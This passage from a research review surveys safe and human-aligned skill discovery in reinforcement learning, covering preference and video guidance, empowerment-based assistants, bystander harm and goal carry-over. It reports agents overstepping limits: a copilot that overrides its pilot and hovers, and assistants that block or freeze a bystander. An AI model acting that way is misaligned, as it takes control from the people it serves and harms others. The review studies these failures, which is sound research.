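An agent can learn safe skills and still act unsafely during training. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* notes that an earlier method, safety-aware skill discovery, looks for skills that meet safety limits but does not enforce those limits during exploration. A critic also needs examples to learn what failure looks like, and these must come from a simulator, recordings or the agent's own mistakes.

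### Guidance from preferences and videos

Some unwanted behaviour is easier to recognise than to define in advance. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, show a person two short clips of the agent and ask which is better. A network learns to predict these choices, and its score becomes part of the reward:

*r* = α*r*ₕᵤₘₐₙ + (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*.

The second term rewards distance travelled in the direction of the skill code, as in METRA. A higher α gives more acceptable skills but less variety. The right balance may differ between users, so one version of the method gives the policy α as an input that the user can change after training.

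In a two-dimensional room with hazards, the method avoided the dangerous areas and still covered the safe ones well. SMERL, an earlier method that first maximises a task reward and then varies the solutions, also kept to acceptable behaviour but covered less of the room. Most of the preferences came from a program with a hidden reward function, not from people. The preferences offer no protection at the start of training, when Hussonnois and colleagues set α to 0 because an agent that moves incoherently gives people little to compare.

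Kim and colleagues use videos instead. Their method, DoDont, trains a network *p̂* to distinguish four videos of wanted behaviour from four of unwanted behaviour, then multiplies METRA's reward by the result:

*r* = *p̂*(*s*, *s*′) × (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*.

The four-legged robot learned to run upright when given videos of running as good examples and random movement as bad ones. It also covered more ground than with METRA, because running took it further than rolling. Guidance can increase coverage, but a count of positions does not measure how many kinds of movement the agent no longer learns. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weighting, with scores from large pretrained models, and removed flipping and rolling from a simulated cheetah's skills.

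Multiplying the reward by a low weight removes the reward for a bad step but does not punish it, so the agent may still take that step to reach later rewards. Suppose cell 5 is dangerous and φ is the cell number. Walking from cell 0 to cell 9 normally earns 9. If *p̂* is 0 for the steps into and out of cell 5 and 1 elsewhere, the walk still earns 7, while stopping in cell 4 earns only 4, so the agent crosses the dangerous cell. Adding a penalty of 10 for entering cell 5 would cut the full walk's total to −1. The agent would then stop in cell 4 and never reach the last five cells. Despite the weakness of multiplying, Kim and colleagues report that DoDont learned to avoid unwanted behaviour in their tests.

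### Restricting which variables count

Designers can also leave a variable out of the reward, as Ji and colleagues did with the agent's health in Craftax-Classic. But the agent then has no direct incentive to learn skills that affect that variable, including useful ones such as healing.

Leaving a variable out of the reward does not protect it. If an entropy reward does not include a vase's state, the agent gains no reward by breaking the vase, but it also has no reason to walk around it when it is in the way.

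### Empowering a person

An assistant can instead maximise the empowerment of the person it helps. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this for cases where the assistant does not know the person's goal. Their reward is

*r* = *r*ₒₜₕₑᵣ + *c* × (the person's empowerment),

where *r*ₒₜₕₑᵣ covers other requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight.

In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements always succeeded when it had two goals to choose from, one of them correct. When every square was a possible goal, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded without considering goals, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the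 other assistant chose between two goals.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how much the final positions varied. Adding this measure to the copilot's landing reward raised the success rate from 17% to 33%. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have reduced the options.

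In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the random continuations with the person's actual behaviour. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's present action and later states. Contrastive learning trains two networks to predict the future, one that is given the person's action and one that is not. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores. They tested the assistant in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, using a program that imitated human play as the person. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for Du and colleagues' method.

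Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Real goals are spread less evenly. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them from having one. Effective empowerment also doesn't count some useful help. If a person's next action is completely predictable, it carries no information, so the measure is zero however much the action achieves.

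Ellis and colleagues use this last property to train coding assistants. When a programmer is writing predictable code, each keystroke conveys little information, so the assistant should write that part and stop at the programmer's next real decision. Their method selects the longest continuation from existing programs whose combined probability under a language model stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 1/16 and token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, it keeps the first three tokens (0.36) and drops the fourth (0.036). The assistant then trains on the selected text.

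In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of the accepted text. Its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have just liked shorter, safer completions. The method never measures what a programmer can achieve afterwards, and all the tests used competition problems.

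Helping one person can reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small grids with movable boxes. The table shows how often the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a random assistant did, in 100 layouts per row:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
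|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but it lowered the user's task reward. Each empowerment value covered only the next three steps, but the assistant learned to maximise their discounted total over a whole episode, so the short horizon did not prevent these side effects.

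### Goals that persist from earlier training

An agent may also carry habits from reward-free pretraining into its later task, so Rajeswar and colleagues discarded their robot arm's exploration policy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how to predict such carry-over, but their agents received task rewards in both training phases.

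Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some then trained for another three million steps with a different object. Each agent was tested on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together, to see which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. In agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept their preferences from the first phase of training after the second.

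Brown and Young's model of this process gives each feature a value and assumes that training raises the total value of the goal's features to a fixed level, then stops. In a simplified version, that level is 4 and the values of all features being trained rise at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamond, leaving red at 3, cross at 2 and diamond at 1. The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the red diamond at 4, although its latest training rewarded only the red diamond.

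The full model has 57 parameters shared by all the agents. After fitting it to agents with one phase of training, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the phases did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effect of order. Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same kind of network and learning algorithm. A similar test with curiosity or empowerment in the first phase would show whether an agent keeps seeking surprise or control after the reward for it ends.
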